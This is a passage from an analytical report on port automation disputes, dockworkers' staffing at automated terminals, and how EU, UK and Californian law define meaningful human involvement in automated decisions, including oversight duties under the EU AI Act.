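Her reasoning still leaves the union some arguments. She assessed the parts of the remote crane project "cumulatively", so a company cannot avoid the appendix by asking a court to look at each function of a single project separately. She did not decide whether a court may add together projects approved at different times. The union could argue that a court should, because the appendix covers changes "during the life of the Enterprise Agreement", so the natural comparison is with the terminal as it was when the agreement began. Even if that argument succeeded, a new agreement would presumably restart the comparison.

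Better drafting could solve more of the problem. The parties could set a fixed date for comparison, as the West Coast clerks' contract does with 1 July 1978 for documentation work. They could also list events that always trigger negotiation, such as a driver taking charge of a second crane or a container landing without anyone steering it. The ILA instead got employers to give up all remote operation of quay cranes until 2030.

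Around the time of the hearing, the union demanded a 28-hour week with no loss of pay, arguing that automation would reduce labour hours (Newton, 2026, *DP World and MUA clash in Federal Court over Fremantle automation plan*). Appendix 4 might not have delivered that, since it fixes the week at 32 hours unless both sides agree to change it. Industry observers expect the ruling to influence negotiations at the company's other terminals (Newton, *Court backs DP World crane technology upgrade*). The union has not publicly announced an appeal.

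### Who appoints the panel

Both sides accept that Appendix 4 applies to some of DP World's projects at its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. For those projects, they disagreed about who would sit on the panel, which delayed its formation. The appendix provides for three members: "Each party will nominate one member with one agreed presiding panel head." Shariff (2026), in *DP World Sydney Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*, had to decide who counts as a party.

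DP World argued that the company and the union each choose one panel member and together agree on a third, who presides. Five employees argued that the workforce at each terminal is also a party, so the company, the union and the employees would each nominate one member, and the three parties would then agree on which nominee should preside. This would have produced a panel with two members from the workers' side and no neutral member. The union originally accepted the company's reading but later supported the employees.

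Shariff ruled for the company in May 2026. The appendix requires DP World to give its staffing data to the union, not to employees in general, so the "parties" who negotiate using that data must be the company and the union. The agreement also has no procedure for hundreds of employees to choose one panel member. Under another clause, the union's branch secretary appoints employee representatives, so the union might have helped choose two of the three panel members. Shariff doubted that the drafters intended this for an "independent" panel, though he treated the point as secondary.

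The ruling may help individual workers. If only the company and the union are parties, the panel's decision binds only them, and DP World's lawyer accepted that it would not bind employees. A worker who objects to a new roster can still bring a grievance or take a dispute to the national tribunal. Shariff left open how far the union, which is itself bound, could support that worker, so the worker may have to proceed without much help.

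### Preserving work in US law

American dockworkers' clauses face a different legal risk. Federal labour law forbids a union to pressure one company to stop doing business with another. A clause that reserves work for union members can look like such pressure, because an employer may have to refuse goods that outsiders have handled. The union defends such a clause as work preservation.

The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine in two cases about the ILA's container rules. The rules required dockworkers at the pier to pack or unpack certain containers that outside firms would otherwise have handled within 50 miles of the port. In 1980 the Court set a two-part test, which *Int'l Longshore & Warehouse Union v. NLRB* (Christen, 2026) restates. The union must aim to preserve work that the employees it represents have traditionally done, and the employer who signed the contract must have the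 power to give them that work. If that employer lacks the power, a court may infer that the union is really trying to influence whoever has it.

Technology makes "traditional work" hard to define. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law, had looked at the container work as inland employees did it after containers arrived. The Court rejected this approach because under it a union could never preserve work that an innovation had moved elsewhere. It told the Board to take a wider view, so that the law would not push unions and employers into "intransigence" when adapting to new machines. In 1985 the Court upheld the rules, holding that an agreement genuinely meant to preserve work is lawful even if it severely affects other workers' jobs.

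The doctrine still succeeds as a defence. In a case about a dock in Alaska, the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the doctrine defeated all of the plaintiff's claims. But it protects only a union's freedom to make and enforce such a bargain. It does not give anyone a right to a human operator, and it is less useful when two unions have bargained for the same work.

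### Two promises of the same work

At Terminal 5 in Seattle, SSA Terminals had promised the same repair jobs to two unions. Its contract with the ILWU included Section 1.72, the 2008 clause that gave the union repair work in return for accepting automation. Its contract with the International Association of Machinists (IAM) gave that union's mechanics any future maintenance work "created by advancements in technology". IAM members had long repaired SSA's equipment in Seattle, and ILWU members moved the cargo.

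When SSA reopened the modernised terminal in 2019, it gave the repair work to the ILWU, which the Pacific Maritime Association said the coast contract required. The IAM threatened to strike. SSA asked the Board to choose between the unions under a procedure Congress created in 1947 for such disputes, and in 2020 the Board chose the IAM.

The Ninth Circuit's *International Longshore and Warehouse Union v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), an unpublished decision that accompanied the main ruling, describes the evidence on which union's mechanics SSA preferred. SSA's chief operating officer, Edward DeNike, first declined to state a preference because choosing one union would mean he would "have a problem with the other". He then said that with no contracts to consider he would have hired the IAM mechanics. He estimated that SSA would need about 15 mechanics from the ILWU but only seven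 or eight from the IAM, whose members already worked at nearby terminals and could move between them. ILWU mechanics also worked nine hours and were paid for ten. The Board treated the two contracts as cancelling each other out and relied on preference, past practice, training and cost.

A union that bargains to keep people employed seeks terms that require more workers or more paid hours. Those terms raise the employer's costs, which counts against the union when it competes with another union for the work.

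The ILWU went to arbitration, arguing that SSA had broken Section 1.76 by failing to state a preference for the ILWU at the hearing. That section requires employers to defend the ILWU's work in legal proceedings. The union asked the arbitrator to suspend SSA's right to automate until the company complied, a penalty similar to the one the 2022 contract later introduced. The arbitrator ruled for the union and ordered SSA to pay for work the ILWU's mechanics lost in future.

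SSA and the IAM then complained to the Board that the ILWU was defying the Board's decision. The ILWU replied that it was only preserving work its contract had promised. The Board rejected that defence in April 2023, finding that ILWU members had done SSA's repair work only temporarily or inconsistently, according to The Maritime Executive's *NLRB Rules Against ILWU in Dispute Stemming from Automation Agreements* (2023). The Board reasoned that a union could not use the work-preservation doctrine to expand into new work.

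In June 2025, a three-judge appeals panel set aside the Board's order in *Int'l Longshore & Warehouse Union v. NLRB*. Miller (2025), writing for the panel, held that the court's 2020 precedent, *Kinder Morgan*, required the judges to accept the defence. Miller also wrote a separate opinion. That December, the court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit to Rehear Case on NLRB Ruling in Union Port Feud* (2025). On 20 August 2026, the 11-judge panel overruled the relevant passage in *Kinder Morgan* and upheld the Board's order.

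Writing for the court, Christen reasoned that the work-preservation test exists to distinguish a union's dispute with its own employer from pressure on outsiders. The test doesn't help when two unions claim the same job from the same employer, because each is clearly dealing with its own employer. Each union can also truthfully say that it wants to preserve work its contract promises. If that were a defence, the losing union could ignore every decision the Board made.

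The ILWU and the employers' association, which took the union's side against one of its own members, asked for an exception for clauses negotiated to deal with modernisation. They argued that such clauses reduce conflict over new technology. Christen accepted that the clauses have benefits, but she saw no way to limit the exception, because such clauses are common and both contracts in the case contained one. She added that the Board must still consider the promises in the contracts and define traditional work broadly when new technology has caused the dispute.

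The ruling weakens the exchange the ILWU made in 2008, although Terminal 5 was not a driverless terminal and part of the disputed work concerned equipment that supplies ships with electricity from shore. Employers keep the right to automate, but the union can lose the repair work it received in return wherever a rival union has a competing contract and a better record at the site. The Board ordered the ILWU to ask the arbitrator to withdraw his award. The Board would probably also find unlawful pressure if the union used the newer penalty, which removes an employer's right to introduce technology, against an employer that was obeying such a decision. The ruling does not prevent the ILWU from enforcing the exchange where no other union claims the work.

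### The Norfolk suit

In August 2025 the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority and its chief executive over the installation of semi-automated yard cranes at Norfolk. The union alleged that nobody had followed the notice and review procedure in its new contract, according to The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency*. It asked the court for a declaration and a permanent order against further interference with the contract.

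The case was difficult because the defendant was the authority. Virginia law bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the authority has a separate operating company, Virginia International Terminals, which belongs to the employers' group that signed the ILA contract. The authority argued that the operating company was the employer and that the authority itself had no duty to recognise the contract.

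Judge Jamar Walker dismissed the suit in February 2026 without prejudice, which means the union may file it again. Chirls writes in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the judge's reasons were mainly technical and that he "acknowledged the facts" in the complaint, including that the operating company had installed the cranes without consulting the union. That acknowledgment should not be read as a finding, because a court considering dismissal at this stage normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. No court has yet decided whether the operator broke the contract. The union does not appear to have refiled or appealed.

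If the suit returns, the union will again have to connect the public port authority, which it accuses of interference, to a contract that binds only the operating company. At Tacoma, a similar division between port and employer helped the ILWU, because the port owned the cranes and the union could petition it to refuse the equipment. At Norfolk, the authority wanted the cranes and could respond to the union's complaint by saying that it was not a party to the contract.

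## What people do at automated terminals: staffing, hours and remote operation

Three Californian terminals have introduced automation under the West Coast contract. TraPac in Los Angeles began using driverless machines in 2014, and Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT) opened its automated site in April 2016. APM Terminals was still testing automation on a quarter of Pier 400 in May 2022, as Nacht and Henry (2022) reported in *Terminal Automation in Southern California*. All three still need people. At TraPac and LBCT, workers spend much less time on each container than they would at a conventional terminal, but the two terminals now pay for more hours in total.

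### The work that remains

The largest group of jobs lost to automation was driving containers between the quay and the yard. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* lists 15 jobs in a conventional gang: eight tractor drivers, four people who direct vehicles under the crane, two crane operators and a signalman. Driverless vehicles remove the eight drivers, or 53 per cent of the gang. In April 2014 the Los Angeles Harbor Department gave the same figure for the fall in workers per crane at TraPac, so it probably assumed a similar crew. It expected an 85 per cent cut for each yard crane, which would leave about one worker where there had been almost seven.

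Work on the ship has changed much less. Longshore workers told the UCLA Labor Center that lashing, one of the hardest and most dangerous jobs, is also among the most resistant to automation. Their evidence suggests that automation replaces the driving but leaves much of the heavy work, whereas researchers at the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation had argued that it tends to remove the more physically demanding work.

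At LBCT, 72 self-driving vehicles carry the containers. The stacking crane operators sit in a control room and handle "confirmations and exceptions", according to *Where there's a will, there's a way* by ABB, which supplied the automation for the terminal's cranes. A confirmation is presumably a person's approval of a step the system has already prepared. Clerks and some of the maintenance crew share the room. One screen shows the state of all the lifting equipment, and the maintenance crew can clear many faults without going out to the crane.

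In autumn 2016 TraPac, which already used remote drivers for part of its stacking cranes' work, started using automated rail cranes. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 2016*, an ILWU driver can operate these cranes remotely, or they can run by themselves. Whether a person is driving one therefore depends on the mode the terminal has chosen.

Much less is public about Pier 400, but the dispute over its digital codes showed that the automated side relies on the conventional side to inspect some refrigerated containers.

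Remote operators do very different jobs. Some supervise the system for a few seconds in each crane cycle and others complete whole moves, according to World Cargo News. Some work from a full crane driver's chair and others from an ordinary office desk.

### Cranes per operator

Four people can control all 48 of LBCT's stacking cranes, according to LAist's *Robots steal port jobs — but they also fight climate change*. In a promotional video quoted in Port Technology's *Watch ABB’s Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*, Eric Gonzalez, one of the operators, described three desks "babysitting" 32 cranes. At one terminal in Singapore, each operator is responsible for up to five yard cranes and steps in only when needed, according to *The World’s Transshipment Hub Automates Crane Operation* on the trade blog Crane Market. ABB tells customers that one person can supervise around 25 automated stacking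 cranes, but that a quay crane usually still needs its own operator because so much of the work is manual.

The last column of the table divides an hour by the number of cranes. The result is the most time the operator could give each crane, on average, without pausing.

| Cranes | Cranes per operator | Most operator time per crane, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Quay cranes (ABB) | Usually 1 | 60 minutes |
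| Singapore yard cranes (Crane Market) | Up to 5 | 12 minutes at the full ratio |
| LBCT stacking cranes (Port Technology) | About 11 | Under 6 minutes |
| LBCT stacking cranes (LAist) | 12 | 5 minutes |
| Stacking cranes in general (ABB) | About 25 | Under 2½ minutes |

ABB sells these systems, so it has a reason to quote a high ratio. The LBCT figures are more reliable because they come from a working operator and a reporter who toured the terminal with a union official, and the two sources nearly agree. LBCT can run 48 yard cranes with four operators, while the East and Gulf Coast contract would require at least 48 operators for the same number of newly deployed cranes whenever ship and truck work overlapped.

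### An illustration: three cranes or nine

Suppose a yard crane needs a person 30 per cent of the time, the upper limit implied by the TraPac award. Each crane then takes 18 minutes of an operator's hour, so one operator can cover three cranes with 54 minutes of work. If better software cuts the share to 10 per cent, each crane takes six minutes, and one operator can cover nine cranes in the same 54 minutes.

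Nine cranes now have one operator instead of three, so each crane gets a third of the human time it had before. A person still operates each crane, and that person is as busy as before. A clause that requires only that a union member operate the machine therefore applies equally well in both cases.

The averages also don't show how often two or more cranes need the operator at once. If calls come at random and independently, and three cranes each need the operator 30 per cent of the time, then for 34 per cent of the time no crane needs the operator, for 44 per cent exactly one does, and for 22 per cent two or three do. With nine cranes at 10 per cent each, at least two need the operator about 23 per cent of the time. During these overlaps at least one crane has to wait, and the real queue would be longer because a crane that is still waiting adds to the next overlap.

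A terminal can shorten the queue by giving each operator fewer cranes. With three cranes at 10 per cent, calls overlap less than 3 per cent of the time, but the operator has nothing to do for 42 minutes of each hour. Employers adopt remote operation largely to get rid of such idle time. Hughes reports in *Off the dock* that a yard crane driver in a cab may be idle for as much as 20 per cent of the day. Thomas Gylling of the crane maker Konecranes told Hughes that separating operators from their machines raises their productivity by at least 25 per cent. Filling all the idle time would produce a 25 per cent gain, because a driver who had worked 80 minutes in every 100 would now work all 100.

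Sharing the cranes among several operators helps because a call can go to whoever is free. ABB's head of port sales also told Hughes that colleagues can take over someone's cranes during a break. But if every operator already has 54 minutes of work an hour, the pool has little spare time to handle a sudden run of calls.

Waiting usually only delays a truck. Problems that the machine does not detect are more serious, because no one is alerted. One person told the UCLA Labor Center about a driverless vehicle at a Long Beach terminal that caught fire because of a battery fault, which routine human oversight would probably have prevented. Operators also depend on the data link. Thomas Rucker, a vice president at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama, told Hughes that if the connection to an automated crane fails, "you are at full stop". A driver in a cab can keep working by radio, but more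 slowly.

Ratios of cranes to operators do not measure the operators' attention or skill. Gonzalez had driven cranes for 20 years before he moved to the control room, and the other LBCT operators in ABB's account had also worked in cabs. They learned on thousands of ordinary lifts that the software now performs. Their successors may get only the awkward ones, perhaps after practice on a simulator. Rucker reported less absenteeism after the change at Manzanillo and said that the terminal had chosen motivated "A-type personalities" for its control centre. The lower absenteeism suggests that the work suits the people chosen for it, but it does not show whether they notice mistakes. Judging that would require terminals to publish how often operators overrule the software, how quickly they answer calls and how many errors they miss.

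### More hours, less work per container

Employers and the union have each paid for a study of employment at LBCT and TraPac, and the main results seem to conflict. Nacht and Henry, commissioned by the Pacific Maritime Association, found that paid ILWU hours at the two terminals rose 31.5 per cent between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9 per cent at the other Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals. Flaming and Burns (2022), funded by the ILWU, estimated in *Someone Else’s Ocean* that automation at the same two terminals eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021.

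| Study | Paid for or required by | Method | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Harbor Department | The port | Staff forecast for TraPac | Work equal to 400 full-time jobs in 2011 | 160–200 fewer longshore jobs, partly offset by more than 40 new mechanics |
| Nacht and Henry | Employers | Comparison of paid hours in 2015 and 2021 | Each group's own hours in 2015 | Up 31.5% at automated terminals, 13.9% elsewhere |
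| Flaming and Burns | Union | Hours of dock work per container | The work expected without automation | 572 fewer full-time-equivalent jobs a year |
| UCLA Labor Center | State of California | Interviews, stakeholder panel and review of other studies | None | No new job count; doubts about productivity on both sides |
| GAO | US Congress | 34 interviews and a literature search | None | Mixed reports; too little research for broad conclusions |

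Both headline results can be correct. In Nacht and Henry's study, the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled between 2015 and 2021 while hours rose 31.5 per cent, so hours per container fell by at least a third. Nacht and Henry also write that the automated terminals processed containers up to twice as fast, but the chart behind that statement plots container volume per hour of ILWU labour. It shows that a container needed as little as half the labour, not that it spent half as long at the terminal. The Pacific Maritime Association has since presented the lower labour per container as an advantage, promoting modern terminals as "moving more cargo per work hour".

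Both sides rely on the same employment records. Flaming and Burns, who work for the Economic Roundtable, a research nonprofit, analyzed more than 25 million of the employers' shift records, according to the Economic Roundtable. They differ from Nacht and Henry mainly in the comparison they make. Nacht and Henry ask whether the automated terminals paid for more hours than before, while Flaming and Burns ask how many more hours the same cargo would have required without automation.

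The source of the extra cargo therefore matters. According to the UCLA Labor Center, Flaming and Burns found that the two terminals' share of local containers doubled from 9 per cent in 2013 to about 18 per cent, mostly because cargo moved from nearby conventional terminals. Suppose a container takes an hour of work at a conventional terminal and 40 minutes at an automated one. If 300 containers move, the automated terminal gains 200 hours of work and its neighbours lose 300. The automated terminal can report growing employment even though dockworkers as a whole have lost 100 hours.

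Employers answer that without automation the cargo might have left California. Nacht and Henry argue that Los Angeles and Long Beach have almost no room to expand, so they must stack containers more densely or lose business to other ports. In 2014 the Harbor Department agreed that losing cargo to an automated competitor could eliminate more jobs than automating would. But in an earlier draft, the department found that the port's long-term capacity depended mainly on its berths, so automation did not appear to raise the total volume the port could handle. If that is right, automation protects jobs only by making the port cheaper or faster.

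The employers' comparison has other weaknesses. Nacht and Henry call 2015 the last year before automated operations, but TraPac had started a year earlier. Its hours in 2015 may therefore have been low already, which would exaggerate the later growth. The comparison ends in 2021, when pandemic imports reached a record and the two ports handled 17 per cent more cargo than the year before. The Congressional Research Service notes that rising or falling trade may outweigh automation's effect on jobs. The figures also exclude mechanics, whose work automation tends to increase, and this omission probably weakens the employers' case. Without mechanics' hours, readers also cannot tell from the study whether the ILWU received the repair work promised in 2008.

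Flaming and Burns's estimate depends on assumptions too, since nobody can observe how much labour the cargo would have needed in a port without automation. The loss they estimate comes from shifts that employers do not offer, not from the dismissal of 572 people. According to LAist, employers laid off no union dockworkers in those two years, and the contract guarantees base wages. In 2014 the Harbor Department calculated that if 160 lost jobs were spread over 9,000 longshore workers, each would lose less than an hour of work a week, but the loss is unlikely to be spread so evenly. Casual workers take the shifts that registered members leave, and they must build up hours over several years before they can register, so fewer shifts could delay their entry into the union.

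In 2014, before the TraPac terminal automated, union and company representatives agreed that automation would probably cut longshore jobs there by 40 to 50 per cent. The *Dockers’ Future of Work Toolkit*, published by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), presents that range as the actual reduction. For LBCT, the toolkit gives a reduction of 75 per cent, while the ILWU estimated two-thirds and the company would not confirm any figure. A before-and-after headcount is available for Patrick's terminal in Sydney, which, unlike the two Californian terminals, lost workers outright, going from 436 in 2014 to 213 in 2016, after it automated.

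The government reviews are broader but do not measure jobs. GAO looked for data on the effects of port automation and found none. A few interviewees said automated gates had greatly reduced jobs, while others described terminals that kept their gate clerks to verify what the cameras recorded. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. None of the five studies in the table measured whether the remaining workers paid attention, kept their skills or could stop a machine in time.

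### Auckland

The Port of Auckland in New Zealand introduced automation in 2016 and abandoned it in 2022, according to the UCLA Labor Center. Its conventional operation had been the most productive in Oceania. Automation made the port less efficient, and managers responded with unrealistic productivity targets. The Labor Center attributes a rise in injuries and the deaths of three dockworkers to the pressure these targets put on workers. The ITF gives a similar explanation.

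This evidence is too weak for such a serious claim. The ITF cites its own 2023 report on the project, and the UCLA Labor Center summarised events it had not investigated. Neither account explains how each worker died, so they cannot establish that automation was the cause. The UCLA Labor Center's cost figure of $1.2 billion also includes losses to the wider New Zealand economy, so it is not the amount the port spent.

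The proposed mechanism is still plausible. A port that converts a working terminal has to keep moving cargo while parts of the yard are closed or unreliable, and the remaining workers have to make up for the lost capacity. The collisions the union reported at TraPac also happened early in its automation. Elsewhere, automation may have made work safer by keeping people away from machines. One terminal operator told GAO that it had two or three injuries a month before it adopted automated yard cranes and none in the months since. Both effects could occur at the same port, with fewer people in the automated area and more pressure on those outside it.

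When the Auckland project failed, the port had to rely on people and conventional machines again. That would be much harder at a terminal like LBCT, which was designed around driverless vehicles and has only a few people at its crane controls.

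## Legal definitions of human involvement in automated decisions

Dockworkers' contracts mainly protect workers, while laws on automated decisions mostly protect the people affected by the decisions, such as loan applicants, job candidates and drivers who depend on an app. Most of these laws apply only when no person is properly involved in the decision. A company that can point to a human reviewer avoids the legal duties, so it has a reason to overstate the reviewer's role. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain systems whether or not people already take part in the decisions.

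### "Solely" in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

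Whether Article 22 applies depends on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as happening "without human intervention". Read literally, this description would let a company avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve", much as the ILA's phrase "devoid of human interaction" permits a crane that needs a person only occasionally. Courts have read the article more strictly.

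The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but the agency would not disclose how it weighed the data. OQ complained unsuccessfully to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse and then sued.

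SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The lender could say an employee had decided, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the applicant would have no automated decision to challenge.

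The court set no threshold for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, it relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Its test therefore depends on results, with the advantage that a lender cannot pass it merely by adding a signature. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that nobody exercised judgment. A loan officer might study every low score and nearly always agree because the scores are accurate, and under the SCHUFA test those scores could still count as automated decisions.

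### Uber's review team in Krakow

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review itself when it decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It argued that these decisions were not solely automated because a risk team in Krakow investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. A lower court had accepted this argument, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

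The appeal court rejected Uber's argument because the company had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. In the Ola case, WageIndicator reports, the court required a company's monitoring of its automated decisions to be "meaningful and not just a token act".

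Uber lost because it could not prove what the Krakow staff had done, not because the court established that they had done nothing. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the company, since a driver cannot see how its fraud department works. A company that wants to rely on human review now has good reason to record how often its reviewers speak to the people concerned and how often they overrule the software.

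The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind their deactivations, so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. It imposed penalties of €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU.

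The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the amended article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article and the rulings on it stand until those negotiations finish.

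### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

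The change made the definition stricter about the human role but relaxed the rules for decisions that count as automated. Organisations may now automate most decisions with significant effects if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

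Parliament chose a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could reject the software's output but never looks at it, the decision would still not count as entirely automated, whereas a decision made the same way in an ordinary company would lack meaningful human involvement.

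A minister can also make regulations, if Parliament approves them, declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. This could settle hard cases quickly, but it could also make a weak form of review legally sufficient without any change to the Act's wording. On the docks, a union would have to agree to a comparable change.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, tests whether a person can exercise "real influence" before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Its draft guidance also rules out relying on occasional spot checks, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

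The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, compared this standard with what employers do. Most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores and chose who went forward. But the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions. In one case study, software labelled candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button to reject them.

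The ICO thus applies the test to each candidate, and a single hiring round can contain both human and automated decisions. Real review of every candidate therefore takes a long time. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software marks 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. Reading the green applications for five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. Reading the red ones the same way takes another 58 hours, which is much of the time the employer bought the software to save. An employer can instead admit that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. For a rejected candidate, that may well be better than a two-second glance from a reviewer.

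The evidence came from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Volunteers are probably more confident than average that they comply, so practice elsewhere could be worse, but the group is too small and self-selected to give a national rate.

The finding nevertheless casts doubt on another ICO document, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The update cites a government survey in which only 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported automated decision-making. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that true automation is rare because people remain involved. But the recruitment report found that employers often used that description wrongly. The update also cites a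 survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures are also self-reported.

The US privacy group EPIC criticises the guidance for covering "an extremely narrow area". If a manager reviews an application but relies heavily on a biased score, the applicant gets none of the safeguards for automated decisions. Other data protection and discrimination laws still apply, but the applicant may not know enough about the score to use them.

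### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act regulates systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* specifies what the overseer must be in a position to do:

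- understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The provider must build in measures that make this possible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

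These requirements are far more specific than "solely" or "meaningful", but nearly all of them concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 does not generally require a person to examine each output, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A company could assign one well-trained person with an override button to 50 cases an hour or to 5,000. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee 5,000, or that the deployer has not provided the necessary support. Neither article gives a number that would settle the argument, whereas dockworkers' contracts specify minimum crews.

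Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, is the exception. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the closest the Act comes to a manning clause. Because the rule applies to each identification, a deployer that gives the same two people more and more matches to check will delay its own decisions. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

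The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause people to over-rely on a machine, and that the duty to make overseers aware of this tendency is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer controls the workload and decides whether to penalise reviewers who are slow because they often disagree with the software.

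A European standard now in draft could make the duties more concrete. Its contents page, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists sections on overload, testing for automation bias, and three categories of oversight, which are continuous monitoring, intervention when an alert sounds, and retrospective review. Intervention on an alert is close to what terminals call exception handling. Retrospective review happens after the system has acted, so it might satisfy the EU standard for some risks while the decision still counts as solely automated in the UK, where the ICO expects involvement beforehand. DIN says public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

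None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a general duty that supports them. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They must now "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

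The Act covers systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Older systems therefore have an advantage, like the Californian terminals that kept their existing crews when the ILWU won minimum numbers for newly automated terminals. A provider could also argue that each of a series of small updates was too minor to count, as with the crane projects at Fremantle.

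Automated cranes would come under EU machinery law, because the 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law by August 2028. These requirements will cover high-risk AI that serves as a safety component. Software used only for automation or better performance counts as one only if its failure would endanger health and safety, as the failure of software steering a suspended container could.

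### California's three definitions

The California Privacy Protection Agency substantially narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology while drafting rules. The table applies each version to a manager who treats a candidate's score as a key factor but also studies the application and is free to disagree.

| Version | Technology covered | This manager's use of the score |
|---|---|---|
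| Draft, November 2023 | Makes or executes a decision, or facilitates a human one | Covered |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decision-making | Covered |
| Final rules, September 2025 | Replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Not covered |

In the 2024 proposal, software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor". This was close to drawing strongly on a score, as in SCHUFA. Businesses, legislators and the state's governor objected to the breadth and cost of the proposals, and in May 2025 the agency removed facilitation from the draft rules. Under the final rules, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement".

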